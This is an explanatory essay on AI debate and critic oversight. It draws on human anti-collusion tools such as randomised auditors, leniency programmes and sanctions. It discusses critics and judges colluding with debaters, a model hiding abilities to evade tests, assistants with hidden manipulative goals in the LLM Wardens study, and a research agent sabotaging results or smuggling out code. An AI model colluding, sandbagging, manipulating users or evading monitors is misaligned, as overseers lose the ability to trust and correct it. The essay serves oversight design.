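In daily use, a coding agent and the model that monitors it might work together for months, keep notes and recognise each other's style. An organisation could limit this familiarity by changing the pairs often or hiding past exchanges. When Keppo and colleagues let only one of two sellers see the other's past prices, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, they fell from 57% to 42% above it, so hiding information may do less to stop more capable models. Human institutions also rely on leniency, audits and sanctions, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent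 AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI versions of these measures.

### Shared blind spots

Even without agreeing to collude, copies of a model tend to miss the same errors, and training can make this worse. Suppose a solver makes 100 errors and its critic, a copy of the same model, can recognise 90 of them. Training removes 81 of those 90, because the solver loses reward when the critic exposes them, but none of the other 10. The share of errors the critic catches falls from 90% to 9 out of 19, or less than half, although its ability hasn't changed. The errors it misses may also become more common, since they earn the same reward as correct work.

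Opposed rewards can't make a critic report errors it doesn't see. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same concern about trading agents that run the same model. Dou and colleagues compare traders who rely on similar AI models to a cartel that coordinates through a common supplier.

Using different models should help prevent collusion, but it matters how they differ. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. When they paired the larger model with a Q-learning algorithm, the two never settled on a stable high price, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The algorithm disrupted collusion partly because it was erratic, which would be a flaw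 in a critic. An overseer needs a critic that makes different mistakes from the model it checks but is still good at finding errors.

To tell whether a silent critic is colluding or has missed the problem, one could plant a known error in a solution and show it to the critic twice, once in a debate and once in a separate exercise that rewards correct answers. A critic that misses the error both times probably can't detect it. If it reports the error only in the exercise, something about the debate is keeping it silent. The test is less reliable for a model that is deliberately hiding its abilities, since it could fail the exercise too.

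### If the judge joins in

Some sceptics fear that both debaters and the judge could cooperate against the people who run the debate. All three might be copies of one model, and a capable model could put another goal, such as escaping human control, ahead of its reward. Making the debate zero-sum would then give no protection, because the debaters would no longer be trying to win.

The usual reply is that zero-sum training discourages such a deal from the start. If both debaters are ignoring each other's flaws, one that mentions a flaw will win more votes. Training then makes it more likely to do so again, and the deal ends. The little evidence available is consistent with this. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to object to almost everything, including correct solutions, rather than to collude.

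But training can reinforce only what a model tries. In Tran and Yu's experiments, the most profitable response to a cheating seller was a price war, but no language model learned this by itself because the models hardly ever tried it. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the model did learn to start them, though in three of four runs it did so only in situations like the forced ones.

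A critic that never mentions a certain kind of flaw could keep this habit through a lot of training. A model might even deliberately avoid objecting to protect a deal with its opponent, so that training had no objections to reinforce. To rule this out, overseers would need evidence that the critic could not have received much more reward by behaving differently. So far, there are only rough ideas about how to get that evidence.

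The reply also doesn't address the judge, which isn't competing with anyone. Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed unchanged during training, so it could not learn to cooperate with the debaters. A judge that keeps learning alongside them could, particularly if it is a copy of the same model. Including some debates with known answers, and rewarding the judge for getting them right, would give it at least some incentive not to collude.

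## Explicit safeguards against gaming, and what they cost

Testing a judge on questions with known answers is an explicit safeguard, because this kind of audit can catch a bad judge even if neither debater objects. But auditors can have their own reasons to report good results, in which case someone has to check their work.

### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who measure each factory's pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. A team can audit at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm can serve the same factory for at most three years running, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

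Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
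- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it, but the colleges' readings put 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this by 80%, to about 5%.

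Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement can't be due to better auditors choosing to join the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

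Because the new rules were tested as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this rule had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Without repeated readings, a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor. If auditors still depended on plants for future work, repeated readings alone would give them little incentive to tell the truth.

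Honest audits cost more. Under the old rules, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper measurements cost. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, and the repeated readings cost extra. Gujarat evidently thought random assignment was worth having, because in 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors to plants across the state, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant.

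When an AI developer picks and pays the company that tests its models, it creates much the same conflict of interest. The Gujarat remedy would be to assign testers at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their tests. The share of repeated tests can be small if the penalty for a false report is large. If a false report is worth 5,000 to a tester and has a 20% chance of being exposed by a repeat test, the penalty has to be more than 25,000 to deter it. With a 5% chance, the penalty has to be more than 100,000, which a small company might be unable to pay.

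### Immunity for the first to confess

Repeating a reading can expose a false report, but a secret agreement between firms may leave nothing to measure. Competition authorities therefore use leniency programmes, which offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016.

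Suppose two firms have a cartel, and continuing it is worth another 30 to each. Investigators have a 20% chance of convicting both without a confession, and the fine is 100 each. If both stay silent, each gains 30 − 20 = 10 on average. Without leniency, neither has any reason to confess.

Now suppose the first firm to confess pays nothing, and if both confess, each is equally likely to be first. A firm does better to stay silent only if it thinks the chance that the other will confess is less than one in six. If the chance of conviction without a confession rises to 30%, silence brings no gain even between firms that trust each other completely. If that chance falls to zero, silence is better as long as the chance that the other firm will confess is below 37%. So leniency depends on firms distrusting each other and on investigators who might catch the cartel without a confession.

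US experience supports the second point. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) estimates that 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Justice Department came after it had opened an investigation. Personal penalties add to the pressure. Richard Powers, then a deputy assistant attorney general, said the department had prosecuted top executives whose companies missed leniency by days or even hours.

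Leniency's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that are never caught. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) instead studies when cartels were discovered, using all US cartel cases over 20 years. Discoveries should rise soon after leniency begins if it makes cartels easier to detect, then fall if it also discourages new ones, leaving fewer to find. The results fit this pattern around the 1993 reform of the US programme, but a later fall could also mean that the remaining cartels hid better. The evidence for the EU's programme is weaker. Laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, generally find that leniency reduces the number of cartels, though in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

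Firms can also exploit leniency. Marx and colleagues show that a company colluding over several products may set up a "sacrificial" cartel over a minor product and then confess to it. If the authority links leniency across products, the confession can make convictions over its more valuable products less likely. Similarly, a critic in an AI oversight scheme could report a trivial flaw and stay silent about a serious one. An overseer who only counted reports would reward this.

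*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes leniency for AI agents that report collusion, with the largest benefit for the first to report. It also warns that agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Offering immunity without a bonus would remove most of this temptation, because a confession would only cancel a penalty. Two other problems are harder to solve. An AI agent's account may be difficult to verify, whereas a firm can hand over emails that prove its story. Agents that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may also have no agreement to confess to.

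### Surveillance and identity

Authorities can also look for collusion without waiting for a confession. Electricity regulators check bids for signs such as suspiciously close prices, and procurement agencies use machine learning to search for bidding patterns seen in past cartels. These methods identify suspects, so investigators still have to establish what happened.

They also have to know whom to punish. Polymarket's records identify only wallets, so a trader caught manipulating a price can open a new wallet. Changing the rules avoids this problem. Averaging the settlement price made late pushes unprofitable without anyone having to identify the traders behind them.

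AI agents may be even harder to punish than anonymous traders. A developer can copy an agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name, which erases its record. The mapping paper recommends excluding repeat offenders, but notes that nobody has settled how different a model must be to count as a new one.

It also recommends changing agents' names regularly so that they can't form lasting partnerships. This conflicts with punishing repeat offenders, unless the overseer keeps a permanent record of each agent's identity and hides it only from the other agents. Safeguards can also interfere with reporting. For instance, banning free-form messages makes it harder for an agent to arrange a deal, but also harder to report one.

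Unlike competition authorities, overseers of AI can rerun events. They could replay an exchange between two agents with their messages removed and see whether the coordination continues. Even if it does, that wouldn't prove a deal, because two copies of a model may act alike without one. Automated monitors need similar care. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that a collusion monitor can score well in tests for the wrong reason.

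### Penalties for rejected objections

A penalty can also discourage false accusations. In the formula from the beginning, a challenger lost only the cost *c* of raising an objection. Suppose the challenger must also pay a penalty *F* whenever the judge rejects one. A sound objection is then worth, on average,

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *c*,

and an unsound one is worth

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*F* − *c*.

With the original numbers (*R* = 10, *c* = 2, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3), sound objections were worth 4 and unsound ones 1, so the challenger had a reason to make both. With *F* = 2, a sound objection is worth 6 − 0.8 − 2 = 3.2 and an unsound one 3 − 1.4 − 2 = −0.4, so the challenger now has a reason to make only sound ones.

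The penalty works by raising the chance of success that a challenger needs before speaking up. That minimum is

(*c* + *F*) / (*R* + *F*).

The chance of being upheld at which an objection breaks even is 20% without a penalty, 33% when *F* is 2, and 60% when *F* is 10. Since the judge upholds 60% of sound objections, a penalty above 10 deters them too. With *F* = 12, for instance, a sound objection has an expected value of 6 − 4.8 − 2 = −0.8. Any penalty between about 1.4 and 10 would deter unsound objections here without deterring sound ones.

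The margin for error is smaller when a flaw is hard to explain. If the judge upholds only 40% of sound objections about a subtle flaw, any penalty above 3.3 suppresses those objections. A penalty that is too large therefore first suppresses the objections the judge finds hardest to follow, which may be the ones an overseer most needs to hear.

The penalty may also discourage people from looking for flaws. Suppose a search costs 1 and has a 40% chance of finding a real flaw. When *F* is 2, the search is worth 0.4 × 3.2 − 1 = 0.28 on average. When *F* is 4, a sound objection is still worth 2.4, so anyone who already knew of a flaw would report it. But the search is now worth 0.4 × 2.4 − 1 = −0.04, so nobody would search. Raising the prize to 12 makes the search worthwhile again and keeps unsound objections unprofitable, but an organisation that hires human reviewers would have to pay the larger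 prize.

When an AI critic gives up nothing to raise an objection, only the penalty for a failed objection can deter unsound ones. With *R* = 10 and a penalty of 5, the critic would need at least a one in three chance of success for an objection to be worthwhile, so the penalty would deter unsound objections if the judge upheld 30% of them.

No penalty helps when the judge's errors are systematic. Suppose that on some subject the judge upholds only 30% of sound objections but 60% of unsound ones. With the same penalty of 5, a sound objection is worth −0.5 on average and an unsound one 4, so training would teach the critic to raise unsound objections and drop sound ones. Before setting a penalty, a designer should therefore measure *p* and *q* on questions with known answers, separately for different kinds of question.

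### Written rules and enforced sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market to compare enforced sanctions with simply telling AI agents not to cheat, which would take fewer resources. In each round, two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much to make of each of two products. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. In an earlier experiment with this kind of market, language models learned to divide it up, with each firm taking over one product.

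The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with itself and with the other two. They ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second had a written ban in the prompts. In the third, a simple program monitored the market and penalised firms that seemed to be colluding. It started with warnings, then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could eventually suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

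Each simulation then received a collusion score from 0 to 4. The score measured how much more the firms specialised, and how much more a single firm dominated each product, than would be expected of competing firms.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

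The written ban made little difference overall. It reduced the average score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced sanctions reduced the score in all six pairings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. If *d* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the cost of the sanction to the firm, and *G* is the extra profit from colluding, then sanctions deter collusion when

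*dS* ≥ *G*.

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 and there is a 40% chance of a sanction, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 250 to deter it. A written ban carries no sanction, so a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to obey it.

The experiment probably overstates how well the sanctions worked. The monitoring program checked for specialisation and market dominance, the same two things that determine the collusion score. A firm that learned to avoid fines would therefore get a better score, even if it found another way to collude. For example, two firms could keep prices high by each making the same small amount of both products, and the score would show no collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed limits. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the market without rules, which suggests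 that the firms were competing more, but some of that fall came from the fines themselves.

The program also used its sanctions often, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings and intervening in 81 of the 90 simulations. It told the firms their status every round and explained how to recover from a penalty, which may have helped as well. The experiment included no firms known to be innocent, so it can't show how often the program would punish honest ones.

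### Warnings and false alarms

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, measured the harm a safeguard can do when nobody is cheating. They asked 120 people to make decisions with help from an AI assistant, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, like steering the person towards a fund with high fees. For some participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned them if it detected signs of manipulation. The warden could not block the assistant's messages and received no reward for raising the alarm, so it was an explicit safeguard, not an adversarial check.

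Manipulative assistants got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the drop of 19 percentage points was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people less likely to take good advice, lowering honest assistants' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. When an honest assistant asked for access to a folder, however, warned users typically offered to share only the files it needed, which seems sensible.

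Whether the warden is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that being manipulated and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, and that a share *m* of assistants are manipulative. The warden then does more good than harm when

35.0*m* > 8.6(1 − *m*),

which means that *m* must be above about 20%. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful, 2.4% is enough. A warden therefore makes more sense for decisions about life savings or access to a computer than for choosing a restaurant, unless its false alarms become much rarer.

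Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations with language models in place of the human users. Manipulative assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant, so a weaker model can give useful protection against a stronger one. But false alarms did more harm than they had with human users, reducing honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens and didn't require a second model.

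Nobody trained the manipulative assistants to get past the warden. An assistant rewarded for doing so might learn to avoid what triggers warnings, much as the debaters trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to influence their judge. The results therefore show that a warden can stop a model instructed to manipulate, but not that it could stop one trained to get past it.

### Debate in a safety case

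In practice, a developer would have to show that its checks and safeguards are good enough together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case makes four main claims:

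1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best strategies the game allows.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Debate does most of the work in the first three claims, but each also depends on other things being true.

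The first claim requires evidence that neither debater is holding back arguments that would win more reward. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee and don't yet know how to provide it. One suggestion is to stop training the first debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. However, the test won't reveal arguments that both Alice and Bob avoid.

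The second claim depends on solving the problem of obfuscated arguments, perhaps through prover-estimator debate, and on human judgments being free of large systematic errors. The sketch also uses a model to imitate the human judges, since people could not provide enough verdicts for training. This model might collude with the debaters. But it doesn't have to be especially capable, so Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests to show that it can't scheme, which might be easier than proving that a capable judge would not scheme.

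The fourth claim relies mainly on explicit safeguards. The company runs two copies of the agent. One discusses ideas with researchers but can't run code, and the company monitors its conversations. The other runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back a written report and the company resets the datacentre. Researchers use the report only if it passes several separate debates about its accuracy.

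These limits matter because Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are wrong and that smuggling out harmful code would take 50 coordinated errors. The agent would make about 50 errors in 5,000 actions, so the company would have to reset the datacentre well before then. Debate can lower the error rate, and security can raise the number of errors needed to smuggle out the code. If debate is less accurate than hoped, the company can compensate with tighter security or earlier resets, though either would make the agent less useful.

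Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind. They also limit their sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, because continued training can correct an error only after it has happened. That would be too late in settings where a single action could be catastrophic, and for those they offer only some early ideas.
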